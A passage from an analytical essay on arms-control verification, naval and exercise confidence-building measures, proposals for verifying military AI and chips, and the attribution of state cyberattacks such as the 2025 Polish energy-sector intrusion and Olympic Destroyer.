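American officials still did not accuse Russia of a material breach of the treaty's central limits. Satellites could keep monitoring silos and bomber bases, but they cannot count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, so confidence in the warhead count had to decline with each year since the last inspection. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, nearly six years had passed without an inspection. AFP reported that Russia said it was no longer bound by any limit on the number of warheads it could deploy.

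### Advance notice of exercises

Preparations for a military exercise look much like preparations for an attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American governments promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. The Vienna Document, which they adopted in 1990 and last reissued in 2011, extends the notice to 42 days. It applies to activities involving at least 9,000 troops, and governments must admit foreign observers to those involving at least 13,000, according to *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012), from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE's 57 members include Russia and the United States.

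A neighbour can compare the notice with what it sees. Tanks that leave barracks on the announced day and head for the announced training ground are less alarming than tanks that appear without explanation. If the force is larger than promised, or stays after the closing date, the neighbour has an early reason to worry.

The Vienna Document's rules have obvious loopholes. A government can describe one large exercise as several small ones, each under the threshold. The document also exempts exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops, and Russia has held many of these since 2013. On 10 February 2022, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus how many troops and weapons were in its joint exercise with Russia. The Russian ambassador to Belarus said the force was below the limit and "therefore there is nothing to worry about", according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna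 Document*. NATO's secretary general had said a week earlier that he expected about 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus. Two weeks after the request, some of the Russian troops there invaded Ukraine.

No notice could have changed a decision to invade, but the episode shows that a threshold reassures others only if they can check the count. Troop thresholds also work poorly for forces whose strength does not depend on their size. A fifty-person unit that breaks into power companies' networks, for example, will never reach 9,000 troops. According to the OSCE, governments were supposed to keep the document current by reissuing it at least every five years, but they have not agreed on a new version since 2011.

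### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets they usually flew from there, and the crew of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola Peninsula thought it resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been the start of a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion at high altitude might have blinded the radars. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal for consulting commanders and authorising a launch, for the first time. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes before concluding that it was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen.

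Norway had told Russia and other governments about the launch weeks earlier. The notice reached the foreign ministry in Moscow but not the radar crew. The foreign ministry had to pass it to the defence ministry, which had to send it through the warning command to whoever was on duty that morning. If any of these steps fails, the result is the same as if no notice had been sent.

Specialists disagree about how dangerous the moment was. Relations with Washington were fairly good, so Russian leaders had little reason to expect an attack, and nobody is known to have come close to ordering a launch. In October 1962, leaders seeing the same radar track would have been much more frightened. A sender can reduce the risk by asking for an acknowledgement from the warning centre itself, rather than from the ministry that receives the letter. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to go further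 and set up a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would look at launch data together, but it never opened.

The chain would be longer still for a test on a computer network, because the person who first sees strange traffic may work for a private electricity company and have no connection with the ministry that received the notice.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s Soviet and American ships shadowed each other, bumped hulls and practised attacks at close range. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes by the American aircraft carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) lists this crash among the events that led to the Incidents at Sea agreement. Washington proposed talks in 1968, but Moscow accepted only in late 1970. Naval staffs then settled the text in two nine-day sessions,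 away from political attention (Smith, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*). The head of the Soviet navy and the US Navy secretary signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

The agreement deals with seamanship. Captains must keep clear of the other side's formations and of ships that are launching or recovering aircraft. They may follow another ship to watch it, but not so closely that they endanger it. They may not simulate attacks, fire objects towards a passing ship or shine lights on its bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each navy gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The US Navy hands its complaints to Moscow's naval attaché in Washington, and the Russian navy hands its own to the American attaché in Moscow. Ships use international signals to show what they are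 about to do. During the first year the two navies added a signalling system of their own. A later US–Chinese agreement lacked such a system, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

The text sets no minimum distances. Moscow wanted fixed ones, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of good conduct, as the historian Moss recounts in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Captains therefore must judge how close is too close. Moss thinks fixed distances are now worth reconsidering, since radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure and cameras can record violations. A fixed distance would also be easier to program into an uncrewed vessel than "good seamanship", which matters for the proposed agreements on incidents between autonomous systems.

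Delegations from the two navies meet every year to review the past year's complaints. Before the first meeting, in 1973, the head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral Blackie Weinel, told his team to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets", according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016). The reviews could work without either side seeking secrets because the crews had been watching each other during the incidents, so both sides already knew what had happened.

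The review also continued when US-Soviet relations were poor. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had harassed the *Harlan County*, an American landing ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting in protest, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow, though it declined the more lavish entertainment.

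The agreement's effect on the number of incidents is less certain than its reputation suggests. Pedrozo, citing an article by a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. But Redden and Saunders (2012) point out in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* that incidents had already fallen markedly in late 1968 and 1969, without an agreement, and then rose again in 1970. Relations were also improving when the navies signed, and Soviet surveillance ships, by then common off the American coasts, had become as exposed to harassment as American ones. Either change could explain part of the later decline.

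Individual cases give better evidence than the totals. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet navy hampered American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The American admiral in command said the interference stopped after the United States protested under the agreement. Lehman said that year that some other Soviet practices had ended after Americans raised them at the annual meeting, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers in return. Both witnesses had a stake in the agreement's success, but they described specific conduct that changed after a complaint.

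Both navies wanted fewer accidents, which explains much of this. A Soviet interpreter told the Americans privately that his admirals worried about inexperienced young captains far from home. China's position has been different. In March 2009 three Chinese government vessels and two cargo ships obstructed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, about 75 miles south of Hainan. The cargo ships tried to snag its towed sonar and then stopped in its path. Pedrozo notes that an agreement between navies would not have covered most of the vessels that harassed American ships in those years, because they belonged to civilian agencies or private owners. Redden and Saunders find that existing rules were adequate. China was using the danger of an accident to discourage surveillance near its coast, so a clearer rule against dangerous manoeuvres would have prohibited what it was doing deliberately.

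Russia's conduct has also worsened at times. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The annual consultations still continued. The two navies met in Moscow in May 2021 after missing a year because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

### Revealing enough without helping an attacker

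The naval rules require little disclosure because the conduct takes place in plain view. Limits on weapons are harder to check. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons for a rival to trust that the state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If no form of monitoring meets both conditions, rivals keep arming even when a limit would leave both better off.

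In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons had to enter sites belonging to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on those services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of their sites. Iraq had bad reasons for hiding things from the inspectors, but it was right to fear that they would help an attacker.

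A count of missiles in silos can meet both conditions. In the earlier example of a state with 400 missiles, satellites have already shown a rival where the silos are. If the rival fires 400 missiles, each with an even chance of destroying its target silo, about 200 silos survive, whether or not inspectors counted warheads the week before. The inspections therefore reveal almost nothing that would help an attack, and ten of them give a 65 per cent chance of catching the 40 overloaded missiles.

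Suppose the state promises to hold no more than ten software exploits. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into computers, and the most valuable ones use flaws that the program's maker has not found. An inspector cannot verify the promise by counting files, because the files could be worthless. To confirm that an exploit works, the inspector has to see the flaw. The rival's engineers can then repair it, perhaps within days. An exploit that had a 70 per cent chance of getting into the rival's network before the visit would have almost no chance after the repair. The rival could also use the flaw against other targets, including the state's own computers if they run the same software.

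The inspection would not expose cheating either, because an eleventh exploit could be on a memory stick in a drawer. Random checks work for missiles because inspectors have a list of silos to sample from and satellites can spot undeclared silos. Nobody can draw up such a list for files that are so easily copied. The state would lose the ten exploits it declared, and its rival would still not know how many others it had kept.

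Some physical weapons fail the test. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that monitoring is harder to reconcile with security when forces are small. Suppose a state has 20 mobile missiles and relies on hiding them. If an inspection system revealed their positions, a rival could fire three missiles at each, 60 in total, and expect only two or three of the 20 to survive. Doing the same to 400 mobile missiles would take 1,200.

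Good measurements can sometimes let inspectors verify compliance without taking weapons apart. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked alike from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but they cannot yet produce evidence of how it will behave that experts on all sides would accept.

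States sometimes voluntarily reveal secret capabilities to impress a rival. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) finds this more likely when the capability can be duplicated and the rival is unlikely to be able to counter it. A cyber exploit rarely meets the second condition, because a known flaw can usually be repaired cheaply and quickly. A state can claim to have powerful cyber forces, but if it reveals a working exploit as proof, it can no longer rely on that exploit. A submarine force's ability to reliably find enemy submarines may be a better candidate for disclosure, because the enemy cannot quickly rebuild its fleet.

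Civilian uses add to the difficulty, because governments want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the difficulty depends on how easily an observer can distinguish the two and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see more if the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Much AI has both features. The same data centre can run a bank's customer service and a military planning tool, and the same model can find software flaws to repair or exploit.

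### What AI and cyber forces could disclose

A state can reveal a good deal about such forces without handing over code or showing an attacker how to get into a network. It could publish its doctrine, including whether it regards an attack on a hospital network as permissible in peacetime. It could describe how it tests an AI system before deployment and who may approve its use, while keeping the test results secret. It could also name the command responsible for offensive cyber operations and say which decisions need a minister's consent. A foreign government that later detects an intrusion would then know whom to call and how such operations are normally approved.

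These disclosures are easy to fake, because a government can publish one doctrine and follow another. They are more useful when a state's conduct can contradict them. A state that says a minister approves every intrusion into a power grid will find it harder to blame a later intrusion on an overzealous officer. States that value deniability therefore have a reason to publish as little as possible.

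Computing hardware is easier for outsiders to check. Large data centres use a lot of electricity, and satellites can see their buildings and cooling equipment. If a state declared where these sites are and how many advanced chips they hold, other states could partly verify the declaration from a distance, much as they can with a list of missile silos. The declaration would show how much computing power the state has, but not how the state uses it.

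Experience with cyber forces suggests which measures governments will accept. Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE members adopted sixteen voluntary measures, including exchanges of information on cyber doctrine. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even unfriendly states may accept such exchanges but are unlikely to let one another observe cyber exercises.

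### Adapting the Vienna Document to military AI

Miotto proposes modelling exchanges about AI on the Vienna Document. Governments would add AI to the defence plans they already share, including budgets, research spending and new doctrine, and officers would discuss these at the OSCE's existing seminars. A state that deployed a new type of AI-equipped weapon would demonstrate it to the others. An army might show an armoured vehicle finding its own route across rough ground, without revealing the software or the data used to train it.

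Miotto's most practical proposal concerns accidents, such as a surveillance drone crossing a border because its navigation software failed. The Vienna Document already asks a state whose forces are involved in a hazardous incident to give the other states information, and lets an affected state request an explanation through a named contact. Miotto would use the same procedure for the drone and have governments record such failures in a shared repository. India could have sent a similar message when its missile landed in Pakistan in 2022. In both cases, the state responsible must be willing to admit a mistake.

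The proposal's main weakness is that it mostly covers the vehicle rather than the software. Miotto chooses this because states will not open their software to rivals and experts do not yet know how to verify it. But two identical drones can behave quite differently if one received a software update overnight, and observers at a demonstration see only what the host chooses to show. The Vienna Document also leaves out warships and the systems that control nuclear weapons. Miotto doubts that governments will amend it soon, given Russia's war in Ukraine, so he recommends voluntary steps, but the most suspicious governments are the least likely to take them.

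*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) adds that AI models are often opaque even to their developers. A government could therefore describe its system honestly and still be wrong about what the system will do, a problem that did not arise in counting warheads.

### Guarantees built into chips

Another proposal, described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), is to attach a small security processor to each advanced AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could provide verifiable statements about what the chip had done, or restrict what the chip could do. In principle this would meet Coe and Vaynman's two conditions, because a rival might learn that a data centre had stayed within an agreed limit without seeing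 the model it was running.

Each government would first have to trust the processor. Its designer might hide a weakness in it and later use it to spy on another country's chips or shut them down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor built to the same specification, with the device locking if their outputs differed. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the processors, so one bloc's enclosure could be placed inside the other's. Duplication would cost more, but they argue that the proposal could still work if overhead rose from, say, 5 to 10 per cent.

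Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they examined one finished device in every thousand, and a manufacturer had tampered with a thousand, the chance of finding at least one tampered device would be about 63 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the overloaded missiles. But while a few extra warheads hardly change the balance between two large nuclear forces, Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

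For deniable operations, the scheme's most important gap is the hardware it doesn't cover. Older chips would need to be registered, and a state could build new ones in secret. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain, but argue that the scheme could still govern the most powerful models, because developing them takes very large numbers of chips. That is a reasonable case for using the scheme to limit the training of such models. The scheme offers much less protection against a cyberattack or a drone strike, because an operator can launch malicious code from an ordinary computer and a drone can steer itself with a chip too small for any register.

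## Attribution: finding who acted and who gave the order

An attacker who launches malicious code from an ordinary computer escapes any inspection or register, so the victim has to work backwards from the damage to a government it can warn or punish. The victim must establish which machine or weapon did the harm, who operated it, which organisation they served and who authorised the act. An investigator can be certain about one of these and know almost nothing about the next. For example, a trail that ends at a rented server identifies a machine, but the hackers who rented it may work for a spy agency, a criminal gang or both.

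### Evidence from the server to the order

Investigators of a network intrusion usually begin with traces such as an unfamiliar internet address or a file whose digital fingerprint matches a known malicious program. They then recover the attackers' code and look for the servers that sent it commands. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) points out that attackers save effort by reusing code and servers, which lets investigators link one break-in to another. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet also wrote the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available.

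Servers rarely reveal who was at the keyboard, but operators' habits can provide clues. American prosecutors who charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 found that the officers' equipment was active during Shanghai business hours and idle at lunchtime. Programmers also leave words from their own language in file names. Both kinds of clue are easy to fake, and the most convincing public evidence that Rid and Buchanan found came from mistakes. For example, the man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, had reused a username in a post that gave an email address containing his real name.

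After a conventional attack, the organisation responsible is often easier to identify than the individuals. Syria could tell from aircraft types and flight paths that Israel had bombed it, without knowing who the pilots were. Hackers wear no uniforms, so investigators may have to identify an individual before they can identify the organisation. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, traced the online name "cpyy" to Chen Ping. Hartley then matched buildings, equipment and military hats in pictures Chen had posted in an album named "office" to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan consider the evidence convincing, though they note that some rival companies are sceptical of research on individual hackers.

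Code is least useful for finding out who authorised an attack. An informant or intercepted conversations between the people who gave the orders would be much better evidence. Without them, analysts have to infer authorisation from the target, the cost and the likely motive. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably some of the same machines to practise on, which few governments could have obtained. Richard Clarke, a former American security official, thought Stuxnet's safeguards against wider damage looked like the work of government lawyers. That suggests a bureaucracy approved the operation, but it does not identify the person who signed the order. Similarly, American officials blamed Russian military intelligence for the parcel fires of 2024 without knowing whether Putin had been told.

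### Combining the clues

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. Technical specialists establish how the intrusion worked. Operational analysts combine these findings with other intelligence and develop competing explanations. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why, and ideally challenge the explanations they receive. The process can also start at the top, for example when an informant warns of an attack before any computer shows signs of one.

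Certainty tends to fall as the questions become more political. Suppose analysts are 95 per cent sure which machines an attacker used. If they are right about that, they are 90 per cent sure who operated them, then 90 per cent sure which agency the operators served, and finally 80 per cent sure that the agency's leaders approved. The chance that the whole chain is right is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62.

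A minister who hears only that the experts are "95 per cent sure" could badly misjudge the case for retaliation.

Evidence from outside the chain can fill gaps in it. An intercepted order may show which agency acted and that the operation was authorised, even if nobody identifies the operators. In the late 1990s, in a case known as Moonlight Maze, intruders stole data from the Pentagon, NASA and American universities. Investigators added intercepts, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment, and attributed the theft to the Russian government with reasonable confidence. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states have enough sources to solve the hardest cases.

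Political context can also mislead investigators. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a 1998 break-in to American military computers that happened while Washington was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The trail led through Abu Dhabi. The Pentagon at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Analysts had seen what they expected to see at a moment when a mistake could have been very serious. Rid and Buchanan suggest having a second team check important cases, but that takes time, and they warn that attribution gets worse when investigators have less time.

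### Two Russian suspects in Poland

On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to sabotage more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant supplying heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity, and security software blocked the destructive program at the heating plant. Thirty-two days later, CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), which linked the servers used in the attack to a hacker group that Cisco calls Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) notes that analysts associate this group with Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

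Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, had already attributed the attack to a different suspect, Sandworm, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. Sandworm is linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. CERT Polska found that one of the destructive programs resembled Sandworm's earlier tools, but considered the resemblance too weak to show who wrote the program. It could not rule out that Sandworm had taken part.

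This disagreement mattered little in deciding whether to blame Russia, since both groups serve the Russian state. It mattered more for sanctioning particular officers or privately warning the head of the agency responsible. On 13 July 2026, Britain and the EU's member states formally blamed Center 16, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. Moscow has repeatedly denied carrying out such operations.

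Almost four weeks after that accusation, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller heating plant. The intruder had come in through a private mobile data network, the kind companies use to connect remote equipment, because a faulty setting let any device on it communicate with any other. Even with a well-resourced investigation, it took more than three months to find the device the attacker had worked from.

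### When a state answers for a proxy

Governments often delegate cyber operations to people outside government. *Honing Cyber Attribution* argues that this delegation, together with gaps in international law, makes it harder to hold the sponsoring state to account. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) says Russia uses criminals, self-proclaimed activists and private companies alongside its intelligence services.

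The usual legal test comes from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible for what its organs do, including its army and intelligence services, even if they exceed their orders. It is responsible for what private people do if they act on its instructions, or under its direction or control. It is also responsible if it later adopts their conduct as its own, as Iran did in 1979 after students seized the American embassy in Tehran.

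Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but was not responsible for their abuses because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough, which is easier to show. The International Court kept its stricter test in 2007. Under that test, a state that paid hackers and let them choose their own targets would probably not be responsible for a particular attack. Refusing to arrest them would probably not make it responsible either, though it might breach a separate duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states.

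Sanctions can cover people who fall outside this test. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the targets of the July measures as operating under Russia's "instruction, direction or control", which is close to the legal wording. It also includes those who act "in support of its strategic objectives". A patriotic hacker could meet that description without speaking to a Russian official. The EU can freeze such a person's assets, but it would need more evidence to treat the hacker's attack as Russia's own.

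A state is also legally responsible when its organs exceed their orders, so establishing its responsibility does not show strategists who made the decision. If an FSB officer exceeds orders, Russia is responsible, but a punishment meant to change the Kremlin's plans may miss that officer. The law also sets no standard for how sure a government must be of its attribution. *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* finds technical and legal obstacles to applying the usual rules to cyberattacks grave enough to justify self-defence, and proposes a model better suited to them.

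### From private confidence to public accusation

The table shows how long governments took to make formal accusations in six cases. The attack on Sony Pictures destroyed data and exposed private emails. NotPetya was a destructive program that spread worldwide from Ukrainian accounting software. In the SolarWinds case, spies hid code in updates to widely used network software. The Viasat attack disabled satellite modems as Russia invaded Ukraine.

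| Case | Attack or discovery | Formal accusation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014, by the FBI, against North Korea | 25 days |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, by Britain and the United States, against Russia's military | 233 days |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 (public disclosure) | 15 April 2021, by the United States, against Russia's foreign intelligence service | 123 days |
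| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022, by the EU, Britain and the United States, against Russia | 75 days |
| German air traffic control | August 2024 | 12 December 2025, by Germany, against the GRU | About 16 months |
| Polish energy plants | 29 December 2025 | 13 July 2026, by Britain and the EU, against the FSB | 196 days |

The SolarWinds figure understates the delay, because customers had been receiving the tainted updates since March 2020. Counted from then, the delay was about 13 months.

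Hurel and Mott write in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (2025) that attribution has become faster and more precise. The six well-known cases in the table show no such trend in formal accusations, although they are not a representative sample. Governments often know who was responsible, or think they do, long before they make a formal accusation. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within a week. According to American press reports, the CIA reached the same conclusion with high confidence in November 2017, three months before Washington publicly blamed Russia.

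Governments have several reasons to wait before publicly blaming an attacker. Publishing evidence can reveal an informant or a tapped line. Allies may want to check the findings before endorsing them, and ministers may want sanctions ready to announce. Ukrinform's *German MFA summons Russian ambassador over national security threat* reports that Germany first linked the air traffic control attack to the hacking group APT28, then used intelligence to connect it to the GRU. Russia called the accusations "absurd" and "baseless", according to The Moscow Times' *Germany Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Air Safety, Election Interference* (2025).

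A government can also make its suspicion known without committing itself. Bloomberg's *Germany Suspects Russia Behind Cyberattack on Top Officials* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an unnamed official in Berlin said Germany suspected Russia of an attack on senior politicians' Signal accounts. The German government could still deny or revise that assessment. Some accusations come too late to have much effect on the original decision to attack. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) names an FSB unit that had targeted the armed forces ministry's email accounts since 2017.

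Private assessments therefore matter most in a crisis. Leaders who believe they know the attacker may move forces or retaliate covertly months before they tell anyone why. The rival, the public and neutral governments then see a response without a visible cause.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program disrupted the Games' wireless network, official website and ticketing. North Korea was an obvious suspect because it had attacked Sony and was technically still at war with South Korea. The program also contained features that pointed to North Korean hackers.

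Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, examined one of the clues linking the Olympic Destroyer malware to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden record to each program, listing the software used to build it. Olympic Destroyer's record exactly matched that of an earlier North Korean program, but its code contained features of a much newer version of Microsoft's tools than the record listed. Someone had copied the record from the North Korean program, knowing that investigators would check it.

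The attackers had been less careful with their servers. A researcher at the American company FireEye traced the infected documents sent to Olympic organisations to a web address that hackers had used against American election authorities in 2016. Within weeks of the attack, American officials told the *Washington Post* that the GRU was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses as cover. The United States formally accused the GRU on 19 October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, by charging six of its officers.

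The false flag eventually failed, but it confused public discussion during the weeks when South Korea might have responded. It also showed that the clues hardest to change deserve the most weight. A forger can copy a file record in minutes, but replacing a network of servers and erasing its links with past operations is slow and expensive.

### How sure a victim needs to be

A small calculation makes the victim's problem clearer. Suppose there are two equally likely suspects, A and B. Investigators find a piece of evidence that would appear 90 per cent of the time if A had carried out the attack, and 30 per cent of the time if B had. The probability that A did it is then

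(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Whether 75 per cent is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. If punishing an innocent state costs four times as much as punishing the guilty one gains, retaliation is worthwhile only if *p*, the probability of guilt, satisfies

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4, which means *p* > 0.8.

The victim should hold back, even though A is three times as likely as B to be guilty. A milder response requires less certainty. If sanctions on a few officers would do half as much harm if A is innocent as good if A is guilty, they are justified when the probability of A's guilt is above 33 per cent.

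A second, independent clue that is twice as likely to appear if A is guilty as if B is would raise the probability that A is guilty to 86 per cent, above the 80 per cent threshold. If both clues come from the same copied file, the second adds nothing. If B is skilled enough at planting the original evidence that it would appear in 60 per cent of B's attacks, the probability that A is guilty drops from 75 to 60 per cent. A false flag can therefore protect its author without convincing anybody, as long as it keeps the victim's confidence below 80 per cent.

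### Cover from an aggressive rival

Baliga and colleagues model suspects who choose whether to attack, whereas those in the previous example had fixed and equal probabilities of attacking. One of several potential attackers may get a chance to strike. The victim then sees a signal, which may miss the attack, identify the wrong state or be a false alarm. Punishing the right state brings the victim a benefit *y*, and punishing the wrong one brings *y* − 1, a loss. The victim therefore retaliates only when it believes a suspect is guilty with a probability above 1 − *y*, which is again 80 per cent when *y* = 0.2.

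Suppose now that the evidence points to B, and that such evidence appears 90 per cent of the time if B attacked and 10 per cent if A did. If both attack equally often, B is guilty with a probability of 90 per cent and faces retaliation. But if A becomes four times as likely to attack as B, the same evidence gives

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69,

and B escapes. B has done nothing to hide better. A's reputation provides the cover, and once B understands this, it has reason to attack more often. Russia's choice of North Korea as a disguise in 2018 fits this logic.

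B's extra attacks make B more suspect again, which keeps the process from escalating without limit. Baliga and colleagues prove that it settles at a single outcome. Their main policy point is that deterring states one at a time can fail. A government that concentrates on its two most dangerous rivals, as American strategy did with Russia and China in 2018, may encourage other states to attack, and those attacks then make the two rivals less suspect.

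Better detection can make matters worse if the victim cannot tell who attacked. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran is the victim and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. Saudi attacks are equally likely to be missed, to look Israeli or to be clearly Saudi. Israel attacks in 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in half. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has a 76 per cent chance of being Israeli, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

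Iran then improves its sensors and detects the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now Saudi only 38 per cent of the time, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli falls to 62 per cent. Iran therefore stops retaliating against Israel as well, and it no longer deters any attacks, although it detects more of them than before.

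Even a clue that identifies an attacker with certainty can make attacks more likely. If American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, they may become less confident in blaming North Korea for attacks that lack it. In the model's example with a single attacker, this raises the probability of an attack from a quarter to a third. Reducing false alarms always helps deter attacks, as does detecting more attacks without making them harder to attribute.

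In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga and colleagues recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. This advice is sensible, although the results of the model behind it depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the victim's detection is. The model also assumes that a victim who is sure of the culprit can always gain by punishing it, which is often untrue between nuclear powers.

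### The blame game

Sometimes a victim knows who attacked and still says nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this as a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker is "vulnerable" if public blame, or the retaliation that comes with it, would hurt it. The victim may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable.

Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain *g*. Blaming an invulnerable one costs it *C*, because it looks powerless or invites further attacks. Staying silent costs *n*, for instance in public anger. A victim that is unsure should therefore blame only if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

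(*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

With *g* = 4, *C* = 8 and *n* = 2, the limit is 50 per cent. If public outrage raises *n* to 5, the limit falls to 25 per cent, so the government is more willing to accuse even though the evidence has not improved.

A victim that knows its attacker is invulnerable should stay silent if silence would do it less harm than an empty accusation. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why, after Israel destroyed Syria's unfinished nuclear facility, Syria did not at first acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Syria had no good way to retaliate, and publicly accusing Israel without retaliating would have revealed that weakness.

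In this model, neither better attribution nor stronger defences will stop an invulnerable attacker. The victim can only limit its own losses, for instance by calming public anger or reducing the harm it suffers from making an accusation. It can deter a vulnerable attacker by reducing what an attack gains or by making blame more damaging. Unequal skill at attribution is also dangerous, because a state that cannot trace attacks and doubts that its rival is vulnerable can expect to become a victim and may decide to strike first. Edwards and colleagues conclude that peace is more stable when both sides can identify attackers, so a government might benefit from a rival's better forensics.

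The game has only two players, so it cannot represent one attacker hiding behind another. Edwards and colleagues also acknowledge that its parameters are hard to measure. But technical difficulty alone cannot explain why governments in the table often delay or avoid accusations. The game explains this by their lack of a useful response.

### What AI removes and what it records

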